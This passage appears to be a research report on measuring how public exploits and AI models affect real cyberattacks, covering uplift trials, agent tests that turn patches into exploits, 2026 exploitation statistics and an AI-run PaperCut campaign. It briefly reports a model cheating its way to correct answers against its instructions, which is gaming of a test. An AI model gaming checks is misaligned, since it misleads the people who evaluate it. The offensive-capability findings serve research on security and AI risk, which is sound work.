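A(i,t) is the number of attacks on flaw i on day t, and E means its expected value. α(i) is that flaw's normal level of attack, and γ(g,t) covers anything that affects its whole matched group g on that day. D(k,i,t) equals 1 if the exploit came out k days before day t and 0 otherwise, so k is negative before the release. P(i,t) equals 1 once a patch is out. The sum leaves out k = −1, the day before the release, because the other days are compared with it.

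If β(3) is 1.1, attacks three days after the release are about three times what they would otherwise have been, because exp(1.1) is about 3. The values for days before the release are a check on whether attacks were already rising. If β(−7) is −0.7, attacks a week before the release, relative to the matched flaws, were about half their level on the day before it, so the exploit may have been a response to the rise in attacks.

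This check will often be impossible for exploits published soonest after disclosure. Householder and colleagues found that half of published exploits appeared within two days of disclosure, which leaves hardly any earlier days to compare. Hourly data would help. Results from later releases shouldn't stand in for these cases, because an exploit that appears after six months may have few targets left.

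The event study also can't measure the effect on flaws with no recorded attacks, because it estimates the effect as a multiple of the existing level of attacks. The researchers would therefore also compare the share of flaws exploited within fixed periods, such as 30 and 90 days, as Mosk does. A simple comparison would need about 430 flaws in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that share from 5% to 10%.

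Some of the worthless exploits on GitHub still attract attention, so they can be used as another check. If recorded attacks rise as much after a convincing fake is published as after a working exploit is, the cause is probably publicity or better detection. If they rise only after working code is published, the code itself is the more likely cause.

To reduce detection bias, the researchers would run their own decoys and keep all the traffic. For each flaw, including the matched ones, they would write detection rules from the description and the patch before any public exploit appears, then apply the same rules to the whole period. The rules need to recognise the flaw, not just one way of attacking it. After the Log4Shell flaw became public in December 2021, Pauley and colleagues saw attackers produce new variants within days that got past the early rules.

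The decoys should respond like the real software, since many attacks take more than one message. They should run on home and company networks as well as in the cloud. Even good decoys will miss attackers who choose a particular victim, so the study would also need records from real organisations, collected using the same detection rules throughout.

The last step is to test for displacement, meaning attacks that moved from other vulnerabilities. Suppose that after a release, weekly attacks on the flaw rise from 100 to 600 while the same attackers' use of other flaws falls from 2,000 to 1,700. The release added only 200 attacks a week, because 300 of the 500 new attacks on the flaw moved from other flaws. The researchers could look for displacement by tracking the internet addresses and tools that used the new exploit, and by checking whether total attacks rise in weeks when more exploits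 come out.

Displacement can also distort the matched comparison. If attacks on the published flaw double from 100 to 200 while attacks on a matched flaw fall from 100 to 80 because some attackers switch away from it, the estimated ratio is 2.5 instead of 2. One remedy is to choose some matched flaws from software these attackers don't normally target. The study should also run for at least a year, because Mitra and Ransbotham's results suggest that an early rise can consist of attacks that would otherwise have come later.

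Even careful matching can miss something that makes a flaw attractive to attackers. A change in publication policy would give a cleaner comparison, because it moves the release date for reasons unrelated to the individual flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made such a change when it gave users an extra 30 days to patch before it published full details. A randomized delay would be better still. Researchers who already plan to publish exploits for patched flaws could randomly choose which ones to delay by a month. No exploit would come out earlier than planned, and the difference in attacks between the two groups during that month would directly measure the effect of publication.

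## Testing what AI adds to an attacker's ability

Researchers can easily randomize who gets an AI model, which they can rarely do with the public release of exploits. In a human uplift trial, they randomly split volunteers into two groups, give both the same hacking tasks and let only one group use AI. The difference in results is an estimate of uplift for people like the volunteers, using that version of the AI.

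The other common test has no human participants. Testers give a target to an agent, an AI model that can run programs and act on the results, and see how far it gets alone. They can repeat this test whenever a new model comes out, while a trial with people takes months. But an agent test has no comparison group working without AI, so it can't measure how much the AI adds to an attacker's ability.

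Testing an AI agent alone can give a rough lower limit for uplift, because someone who can hand the whole job to the agent should succeed at least as often as it does alone. If the agent completes 70% of the tasks and people without AI complete 20%, the agent adds at least 50 percentage points to their success rate, as long as they can set it up and its safeguards don't stop them.

### A randomised trial with 2025 chatbots

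*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a trial that the research institute RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants had access to AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants worked on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which people prove they have broken into a system by finding a hidden piece of text. Three of the challenges were attack chains, which link the steps of a whole attack.

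AI made little clear difference to whether people completed a whole attack. Most of the measured gains were not statistically significant, so they could be due to chance. On the easiest attack chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with a technical background. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave novices some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, more than it helped with every later step. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but neither difference was significant. If AI helped some weaker participants to finish slowly when they would otherwise not have finished, these figures understate how much it sped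 up everyone else.

The models' safeguards were on, so the trial measures what a person gets from an ordinary account. Half of the people with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups.

The published summary describes the control groups only as having no AI access and doesn't specify what they could look up. If they could search the web, the 18-point gain is what a chatbot adds to a search engine. If they couldn't, some of the gain may come from facts that anyone could have found in a few minutes. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) describes an earlier experiment that made this comparison explicit. In June 2023, people with different levels of hacking experience played cyber war games using either ChatGPT or search engines and existing online resources.

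### How many people a trial needs

A result that isn't significant can mean that AI adds nothing, or that the trial was too small to detect what it adds. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²*

where p₀ is the success rate without AI and p₁ the rate with it. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when AI has no effect, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is real. For an 18-point gain:

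| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | About 70 |
| 40% | 58% | About 117 |

RAND had about 78 people per group across all skill levels, so if half were novices, each group had about 39 novices. A trial of that size would detect a real gain of 18 percentage points only 55% of the time if 10% of the control group succeeded, and 37% of the time if 40% did. With a 40% success rate in the control group, a measured gain of 18 points would be compatible with anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 40.

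A trial must be large to show that AI helps novices more than technical users. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 10% to 28% for novices and from 40% to 45% for technical users. To detect the 13-point difference between those gains, a trial would need about 360 people in each of four groups, or more than 1,400 in all.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) covers a three-day competition run by Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, with 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that didn't. Experienced teams gained a lot from AI, while less skilled teams did worse with it. This sample is much larger, but teams chose whether to use agents, and the weak teams that did may have been weaker than the other beginners to start with. The two studies also tested different kinds of AI, so it is still unclear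 who gains most.

### The retest with agents

RAND published the trial on May 28, 2026. Four weeks later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported a retest of the same challenges with newer AI in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. The researchers gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming work, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, rather than comparing groups of people. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them together cost less than $20. The instructions contained no real security knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when a process got stuck.

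The trial's participants had eight hours, and those with AI had some of the best chatbots of August 2025. Its result may well be right for those chatbots, but it is no longer a good guide to what a novice can do. Almost everyone in the trial had failed the harder chains, with or without AI, so the agent's success on them implies an uplift of close to 100 percentage points for anyone who can install Claude Code and use it as the researchers did. Even a very small trial could detect an effect that large. If four people with the agent all succeeded and four without it all failed, the result would be significant at the 5% level.

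However, no novices took part in the retest. A beginner might give up during installation, trust a wrong answer or not notice that a process had stalled. Sperisen and colleagues expect the installation barrier to fall quickly, partly because chatbots can explain the steps. A small trial could check this by giving beginners the agent and recording where they stop.

One AI model in the retest used progress that another model had already made on the same target. This ability is useful to an attacker because a badly cleaned-up server is easier for the next intruder to attack. But unless testers restore the target after each run, they will underestimate the second model's time and cost.

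RAND's challenges were too hard to show uplift in 2025, but by 2026 they were too easy to separate good agents from better ones. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift trials. The solutions they document include shared libraries of standard tasks and versioned test systems, which would let researchers rerun an old trial on a new model, as RAND did, and know that only the model had changed. The tasks also need to be more realistic. The targets in RAND's challenges didn't respond to attacks, and Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can detect an attack and respond.

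### Anthropic's test on real patches

RAND used exercises, while Xiao and colleagues tested agents on real N-days. The information they gave the agents matters as much as the scores. For each of the 18 Firefox patches, the model received the code change, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and versions of the program from before and after the fix. They withheld the advisory, the code that the flaw's finder had sent to Mozilla, and the test that Mozilla's developers had written to check the fix. For the 21 Windows patches, the model received the advisory but not the source code, which Microsoft doesn't publish. The model had no internet access in either case, so it couldn't download any public exploit.

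Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from each set of patches. The Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each, which is less than the $3,000 median price for exploit packages on the Russian market. Buying an AI-written exploit also doesn't require a reputation among criminals.

The weaker models did much worse. Opus 4.8 built two Firefox exploits, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each, and the others built none. None of them completed a Windows exploit, although Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each produced a crash for 13 of the 21 flaws. Any baseline that includes existing AI needs these results. Mythos Preview added at most eight Firefox exploits compared with a world without AI, but six compared with a world that already had Opus 4.8.

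The models also differed in reliability. In a separate test with 50 attempts at each Firefox flaw, Mythos Preview produced a crash every time for seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one. Reliability mostly affects how many attempts an attacker needs, because an attacker who can check the result can keep trying. A model that succeeds in 20% of attempts has a 49% chance of at least one success in three attempts and an 89% chance in ten. Xiao and colleagues allowed three attempts per flaw at each stage, so an attacker who makes more attempts with a weaker model might do better than these scores suggest.

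The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The models' safeguards were off, and the Firefox exploits had to defeat only the part of the browser that runs a website's code, not the whole browser. The models also knew which code change was the security fix. On the other hand, a real attacker can search the web for write-ups and other people's code. Xiao and colleagues didn't time human experts on the same patches, so we can't tell from the test how many hours the AI saved.

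Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced a crash for 13 of them and a complete exploit for one in the "unlikely" group. Xiao and colleagues suggest that these ratings reflect what human researchers find worth the effort. If so, a baseline that uses the ratings to decide which flaws attackers would have ignored may soon be out of date.

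### An open-weight model against Firefox

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran a test without some of the help that Anthropic's models had received. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, describe how the open-weight model GLM-5.3 attacked Firefox during the patch gap, the time between Mozilla publishing a fix in the source code and shipping it to users. Mozilla labels these fixes as ordinary improvements. The model received a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and whatever information was public on the day that version was released (KIberblick, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, 2026). It had to work out for itself which changes were security fixes.

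GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26. For each version, it built a web page that read a file from the visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything. Each attempt had a 48-hour limit, and the fastest success took 12 hours. Computing cost about $1,000 per version.

These attacks target the complete browser, so they come closer to real harm than Anthropic's Firefox results. Mozilla hadn't yet disclosed the flaws, so there was probably no public exploit to download. A month earlier, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) had similarly found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview had five months before. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a slightly longer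 lag.

Six successes out of six is weaker evidence than it would be if the versions were unrelated, because they were three main releases and a small follow-up to each. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which GLM-5.3 found again in every attempt. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159.0 on October 27. Finding it was impressive, but the next version will be harder to attack without it, so the test doesn't establish that every future release can be exploited for $1,000.

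The $1,000 also excludes startup costs. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment, or about $17,000 per version. It spent roughly another $100,000 on similar attacks against Chrome, none of which succeeded. An attacker could skip some of the research but wouldn't know in advance which browser would repay the money. A newcomer has to consider these startup costs, because the $1,000 covers only one more exploit from a system that already works.

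Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call this a "controlled test", meaning that Epoch controlled the conditions, but there was no control group. Ament and colleagues write that such attacks used to take a lot of time and expertise, which is very plausible. But to measure the uplift, someone would have to give the same versions of Firefox to skilled people without AI and see how many they could exploit in 48 hours.

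### What Anyday's 80% leaves out

Anyday Security tried to compare AI directly with the public record. It looked for public exploits for the flaws for which GLM-5.3 had built a working exploit, and found none for 80% of them. It concluded that the lack of a public exploit no longer means that a flaw is safe to leave for later.

That conclusion is reasonable, since the model built exploits that defenders couldn't have found online. But the 80% doesn't show that AI is especially good at exploiting flaws that have no public exploit. Most vulnerabilities have none, so even if the model's successes were random, most would be on flaws without a public exploit. Interpreting the 80% requires knowing what share of all the tested flaws had no public exploit, which Anyday doesn't report.

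Suppose it tested 400 flaws and the model built 100 working exploits, 80 of them for flaws with no public exploit. The same 80% could come from very different patterns:

| Tested flaws with no public exploit | AI's success on those flaws | AI's success on flaws with a public exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33% | 13% |
| 80% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 22% | 50% |

In the last row, the model does more than twice as well on flaws with public exploits. It might have seen some of the exploit code in training, or those flaws might be easy for people and machines alike. In the first row, it does best on flaws without public exploits, which would be much more worrying. Anyday could settle this by publishing the totals.

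It also doesn't give the number of working exploits, so the 80% could be a minor result (8 of 10) or a major one (120 of 150). The search probably missed some public code, because most proof-of-concept reports don't mention a CVE number. That would make the 80% too high.

The costs are hard to compare with those from other tests. Anyday's median cost per exploit was $25.42 and its lowest was $6.36, far below Anthropic's $2,000 for a Windows exploit. If Anyday's figures cover only successful attempts, and failed attempts cost about the same, a success rate of one in four would bring the cost to about $100 per exploit, still far less than $2,000. The rest of the difference could come from easier flaws, a cheaper model or a looser definition of a working exploit.

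That last possibility is worth checking because models sometimes cheat. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 broke its instructions. Xiao and colleagues guarded against cheating by rebuilding each Windows exploit, running it on a fresh machine and having a second AI look for signs of it. Anyday's announcement doesn't explain how the company generally graded its exploits. The announcement also promotes Anyday's own service, so the company has a commercial reason to make the gap between public exploits and AI-built ones look large. The result may still be correct, but outsiders can't yet use it to calculate uplift.

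Knowing how many flaws were already public can change an estimate of what AI adds, as an OpenAI project shows. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, from November 2026, describes a run in which agents found 948 Linux flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. The agents started by looking for flaws, so this was not an N-day test. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, reports that they built working exploits for all 948, at roughly $1,280 each. But people were already discussing a third of the flaws in public, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*. That leaves about 632 flaws that the run may have brought to light, at a cost of around $1,900 each. The number of new exploits could be higher than 632, since public discussion of a flaw often includes no exploit.

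### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests the claim that AI adds little once an exploit is public. RAND varied who had AI but not who had an exploit. Anthropic and Epoch gave their agents no public exploit, and Anyday looked for public exploits only afterwards. A direct test would use a two-by-two design, randomly assigning people to four groups, with or without AI and with or without a working exploit for the target flaw.

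Suppose the share of people who break into the target matches the shares in the earlier worked example:

| | No exploit supplied | Working exploit supplied |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | 60% |
| AI | 30% | 65% |

AI adds 28 points when people have no exploit and 5 points when they have one. The interaction term is the difference between those two gains:

*interaction = (65 − 60) − (30 − 2) = −23 points*

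A negative interaction means that AI and public code partly replace each other, as the sceptics argue. An interaction of zero would mean that AI adds the same amount whether or not the exploit is public. The interaction could also be positive, meaning that AI adds more when the exploit is public. For example, a beginner might fail with either a public exploit or AI alone but succeed with both, because the AI can explain the code and fix it when it fails.

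The trial would need about 104 people per group, or 416 in all, to detect an interaction of −23 points with 80% power. That is more than two and a half times the size of RAND's trial. A trial this large could show that public code reduces what AI adds, but not whether AI then adds a little or nothing, because a measured gain of 5 points among people who already had the exploit would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Detecting a 5-point gain on its own would take nearly 1,500 people per group.

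Researchers could reduce these numbers by having each person try to exploit several flaws under different conditions and comparing each person's results across conditions. The order would have to be random, because people may learn something from the AI in one task and use it in the next.

The interaction alone can mislead if the AI is very good. Suppose an agent breaks in 98% of the time with or without the exploit, while people without AI still succeed 2% of the time without it and 60% with it. The interaction is now −58 points, which looks like even stronger support for the sceptics, but AI adds 38 points even when the exploit is public. The results should therefore include all four success rates, along with time and cost, which can differ even when nearly everyone succeeds.

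The hardest part of the design is keeping the exploit away from the groups that aren't supposed to have it. If the exploit is on GitHub, those groups can find it with a search engine, and the model may have seen it in training. The researchers could use a patched flaw and an unpublished exploit they have for it, or build a new flaw into test software. Then every group could use the web freely, with AI-generated search summaries switched off for the groups without AI.

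Testers also have to choose what kind of exploit code to supply. An exploit that works the first time leaves the AI little to do. Much public code only crashes the target or doesn't work at all, and AI may add most when the code needs repair. Adding a third column for such code would require two more groups, but it would cover the situation attackers meet most often.

Agent tests can already fill in parts of the bottom row. CyberGym is a benchmark in which models try to trigger known flaws, with different amounts of information supplied. noze's *GLM-5.3* lists the results for one older model, GPT-4.1, whose success rate rose from 3.45% with the least information to 17.12% with the most. A test that supplies more information can therefore make an ordinary model look much stronger.

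The ExploitGym benchmark comes closer to the case where exploit code is already public. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that it covers 898 patched flaws and gives the model code that demonstrates each one. Within two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of the flaws and Opus 4.6 for 15. Running the benchmark again without the demonstration code would show how much the code helped the agents, and would require no volunteers. Graders would have to check which flaw each agent used, because Mythos Preview broke into 69 more targets through a flaw other than the intended one.

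Cheng and colleagues also describe a case in which AI improved on public exploit code. The known exploits for a 2023 flaw in Chrome's engine worked only some of the time, and Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. That difference would matter to an attacker who gets only one chance at a target, but the number of flaws with public exploits would stay the same. Researchers running a two-by-two trial should therefore record how often each exploit works, as well as whether it ever does.

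## Checking the estimate against recorded attacks

If AI helps real attackers as much as the tests suggest, records of attacks should show it. Four changes are worth looking for, and each needs a different kind of record:

| What AI would change | Where it would show | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers exploit more vulnerabilities | Catalogues of exploited vulnerabilities | More disclosures, or more organisations reporting attacks |
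| First attacks come sooner | Traffic recorded by decoys and internet telescopes | Faster detection |
| Attackers exploit more flaws that have no public code | A catalogue matched to a dated inventory of exploits | Better detection rules for those flaws |
| Less skilled people carry out attacks | Investigations of break-ins, and files that attackers leave exposed | Simpler tools made without AI |

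Most figures published for 2026 cover the number of exploited vulnerabilities and the speed of attacks. Evidence about skill comes from a few investigated campaigns.

### How many vulnerabilities attackers exploited in 2026

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that VulnCheck added 495 vulnerabilities to its catalogue of exploited flaws between January and June. That was 10% more than in the previous six months, while disclosures rose 45%. The ratio of new entries to new disclosures fell to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

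In November the technology site Clubic reported that the share was still near 1.4%, although the year's disclosures had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. A steady share of a larger total means more exploited vulnerabilities, since 1.4% of 50,000 is 700 and 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400. If the November figure was current, attackers had exploited about 900 more vulnerabilities since June, or roughly 200 a month, compared with about 80 a month in the first half of the year. If Clubic was only repeating the June ratio, we can't use it to estimate exploitation in the autumn.

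Late reporting also lowers recent figures. Of VulnCheck's 495 entries, 148 (30%) concerned flaws that had been public for more than a year. Many flaws disclosed in 2026 will join the catalogue in 2027 or later, so it's too early to compare their exploited share with that of flaws from 2024. When disclosures grow quickly, the ratio of new entries to new disclosures also falls for a while, even if attackers exploit the same share of flaws, because much of this year's exploitation concerns flaws from earlier years, when fewer were disclosed.

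A larger rise appears in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which came out on September 30. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, gives the main figures. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in the whole of 2025. As monthly averages:

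| Exploited vulnerabilities | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| N-days (the remainder) | 2.6 | 6.6 |
| Rated "High Risk" by Google | 2.3 | 9.4 |

The total rose by two thirds, but the exploited share of all disclosures hardly changed. It was about 0.26% in 2025 and 0.23% in 2026.

Attackers exploited N-days at about two and a half times the 2025 rate, and zero-day exploitation rose more slowly. An AI that reads patches would affect N-day exploitation. Greig (2026), in *Google*, quotes the researchers' conclusion that the growth came from "rapid, targeted weaponization" and not "a flood of new zero-days". This conclusion somewhat understates the role of zero-days, which account for about 40% of the increase. Eleven zero-days a month would total 132 in a year, while the highest annual total that Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026)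 report in *Look What You Made Us Patch* is 100, in 2023. On the cause, the researchers say only that it is "possible" that attackers find it easier to use AI on patches and public code than to look for new flaws.

The two catalogues disagree about recent flaws. VulnCheck found that attackers exploited roughly 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 within 31 days, close to its comparison figures for 2025 (194) and 2024 (196). Timing may explain part of the difference, because Google's data include July and August, when disclosures were highest.

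### Whether attacks are coming sooner

The median time from a CVE's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck. Some of the drop comes from a smaller share of old flaws, which would lower the median even if attackers worked at the same speed. Flaws more than two years old made up 26% of the entries in 2025 and 19% in early 2026.

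In 2025, VulnCheck recorded 80 vulnerabilities that attackers first exploited between one and 31 days after publication, an average of 40 per half-year. In the first half of 2026 it recorded 75, nearly double that rate. A tool that turns patches into exploits would help attackers most in these weeks. Over the same period, the number of vulnerabilities exploited on or before the day of publication fell from about 128 per half-year to 116. If organisations now publish CVEs sooner, some attacks that would once have counted as before publication now count as after it, but the fall of 12 can explain only about a third of the rise of 35.

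Rapid7 also reports faster exploitation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*, Rapid7 found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its addition to CISA's catalogue fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean fell from 61 days to 28.5. These times depend on how quickly evidence reached CISA as well as how quickly attackers moved.

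### The flaws that AI discovered

VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%. This is close to the 1.4% rate for vulnerabilities overall, so VulnCheck saw no sign in the data that attackers are more likely to exploit these flaws than others. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) uses the result to counter talk of a "vulnpocalypse".

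But the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 1.4% includes new attacks on flaws that are years old, while most flaws credited to AI are recent. A closer comparison is the 0.6% of all flaws from early 2026 (about 200 out of 35,000) that attackers exploited within 31 days. Many of the AI-discovered flaws had been public for longer than that, so this comparison isn't fair either. With only 14 cases, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%. It is still unclear whether attackers favour AI-discovered flaws.

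There is some reason to think they would. Markovic reports that in the Google study, half of the flaws that AI had probably discovered allowed an attacker to run code remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. The researchers attribute this largely to research programmes' tendency to have AI check important software.

The 1.3% describes who found the flaws, not how attackers exploited them. Hacktron AI, a research agent, found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were within seven. Defenders' use of AI thus gave attackers a new target, whether or not the attackers used AI themselves. By contrast, VulnCheck could trace 126 of the 23,019 findings from Anthropic's Project Glasswing to published CVEs, and attackers had exploited one of those. Most of the findings weren't public, so attackers had no disclosure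 to work from.

### A zero-day built with AI

We can learn things from investigated campaigns that we can't learn from attack totals. For each campaign, we need to know whether a public exploit existed and what the attacker could have done without AI.

In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit that the company believed attackers had developed with AI. The attackers planned to use it widely, and Google thinks its discovery of the flaw may have prevented this. According to beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, which quotes Fortune, the attackers used an AI model to find and exploit the flaw, and Google doesn't believe the model was its own Gemini.

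As with most zero-days, there was presumably no public exploit to download, so AI saved this attacker more than the time it takes to search GitHub. It is harder to know whether the attacker needed AI. Charrier and colleagues attributed nine zero-days in 2025 to groups that were probably after money, so some criminals could already find or buy zero-days. Such a group might have attacked on a similar scale with a different flaw. AI may have helped this attacker a great deal, but if Google stopped the campaign in time, the harm was small.

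### The PaperCut campaign

The best-documented case began on August 31, 2026. GreyNoise, a company that watches attackers through a network of decoys, tracked an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, who used AI agents to break into at least 440 servers running PaperCut, a printer management program. The servers belonged to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries, and nearly half of them were in education. The agents ran in OpenAI's Codex software but used an open-weight model from DeepSeek.

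PaperCut had disclosed the flaws only four days earlier. What else was available, and who else was attacking, can be pieced together from GreyNoise, Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026) and watchTowr's *PaperCut NG/MF Zero-Day*:

| Time (UTC where given) | Event |
|---|---|
| August 27 | PaperCut warns that attackers are already exploiting its software |
| August 28 | PaperCut releases patches, and Rapid7 publishes technical details |
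| August 30, 18:00 | watchTowr's decoys record their first exploitation attempts |
| August 31, 03:44 | A different attacker installs a backdoor on one of the decoys |
| August 31, 14:44 | The attacker with AI starts work and searches for public exploits |
| August 31, 18:39 | The same attacker takes control of a first real server |
| August 31 | Rapid7 notes that a Metasploit module is available |
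| September 1, 08:30 | The mass campaign starts and reaches 11 organisations in 26 seconds |

The AI built a working exploit in about four hours, but this saved the attacker a day at most, because a Metasploit module came out at around the same time. Other people had working exploits before this attacker started. watchTowr recorded more than 1,000 exploitation attempts and watched a human operator type commands.

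AI probably helped more with the rest of the work than with the exploit itself. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes files the attacker left on a publicly accessible server. The attacker used AI to build target lists, attack up to 200 servers at once, sort 291 failures by cause and revise the code for the next attempt. Blackpoint Cyber concludes that AI mattered most because it reduced human effort, not because it introduced any new technique. In terms of the earlier cost model, AI did more to raise the number of attempts one attacker could make than to lower the fixed cost of the exploit.

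More than 1,000 PaperCut servers were exposed to the internet, according to SecurityWeek, so this one attacker may have reached up to 44% of them. The other groups would have broken into some of the 395 organisations anyway. A skilled programmer could also have written a mass-attack script without AI, perhaps in a few days, but more owners would have patched by then. The campaign probably added victims, but estimating how many organisations would have escaped without AI requires data that nobody has published, such as a count of servers that several groups broke into.

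The damage per victim also varied widely. The attacker collected passwords or similar credentials from 280 of the 440 servers, but gained full control of the surrounding network at only 12 organisations. GreyNoise notes that the attacker didn't immediately follow up on every break-in, so that number is low partly because the attacker lacked time or interest. A firewall service also stopped at least one attack.

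The campaign is weak evidence that AI lets beginners do this, because the same address had been attacking products from Citrix, SonicWall and others since early July, and the attacker had a collection of well-known hacking tools. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a case from May in which the AI had less exploit code to write. An agent running on a DeepSeek model picked a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, downloaded the public proof of concept from GitHub and tried to use it. If that code worked as published, the AI saved the operator time but added nothing to the supply of exploits.

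### The patch-analysis framework

The AI framework that Laurente-Ticong described, which turns patches into exploits, became known in November. It was an example of a use of AI that Google's researchers had called "possible" in September.

Such a framework is most useful in the days between a patch's release and the first public exploit. Judging what it added would require a list of the flaws its users attacked, with the date of each attack and the date of the first working public exploit. An attack two days before the public exploit would support the view that AI added something, but an attack two weeks after it would not. People were comparing patched and unpatched code by hand long before AI, so a skilled team could have exploited some of the same flaws without the framework, and the important question is how many it would have had time to exploit.

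### The dispute over what holds attackers back

The security researcher Saxe argues in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks* that most attackers can already get what they want through phishing, stolen passwords and known vulnerabilities, so a better way of finding flaws would help few of them. Saxe also points out that convincing chatbots, cloned voices and deepfakes are nearly free, yet scams and misinformation have increased much less than the strongest warnings predicted.

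A reader replied that reported US losses from internet crime rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025. The reader describes the rise as fairly steady, which means it began before ChatGPT existed. AI may have contributed a lot to it or hardly anything.

*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reaches a conclusion similar to Saxe's by different reasoning. It argues that AI mostly makes existing methods faster and cheaper, and that moderately skilled groups gain most because they can spot the AI's mistakes but used to lack the staff to work at scale. It cites two figures as evidence that exploits aren't the main problem: 82% of intrusions in 2025 involved no malware, and weaknesses in passwords and accounts played a material part in almost 90% of Palo Alto Networks' investigations.

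Those percentages show that attackers rely heavily on passwords, either to get in or once they are inside, but not how many intrusions would have failed without an exploit. An attacker can break in through a software flaw and then use stolen passwords to go further, as the PaperCut attacker did, and investigators could count that as a case of weak account security.

On the other hand, watchTowr's researchers write that a patch, an advisory or even a rumour is now often enough to produce an exploit. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes an open-source developer whose AI agents found an exploit from a rough idea of the flaw, before the patch was public. If attackers can do the same, they can exploit far more flaws during the patch gap. But the developer was an expert, and this was a demonstration rather than a recorded attack.

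The two sides would expect different things to happen as exploits get cheaper:

| Observation | If exploits were not holding attackers back | If they were |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws attacked before public code exists | Little change | A clear rise |
| Groups that used to rely on public code | They keep relying on it | Some start using exploits of their own |
| Programs with few users | Attackers still mostly ignore them | Attacks spread to them |
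| Break-ins by all methods together | Little change, because exploits replace other methods | A rise |

There are hints about some of these in the 2026 record. The growth in exploited N-days fits the view that exploits were scarce, but the figures don't separate flaws with public code from those without. A third of VulnCheck's new entries concern content management systems, which run websites, and many of those involve WordPress plugins. That share is higher than in the past, so attacks may be spreading to smaller programs. But the companies that protect WordPress sites have also been cataloguing many more plugin flaws, and one of them, Patchstack, was the first to report exploitation for 70 of the 495.

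The PaperCut case supports Saxe on one point, since exploits were available with or without AI. It also suggests that the argument about exploits is too narrow. If attackers mostly lack time and staff, as CSIS argues, AI can increase the number of attacks by doing the routine work, even on flaws that already have a working public exploit. Attackers who are content with the exploits they have, like the work-averse ones described earlier, may still want an assistant that can use those exploits on 500 servers overnight.

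### Why comparing two years can mislead

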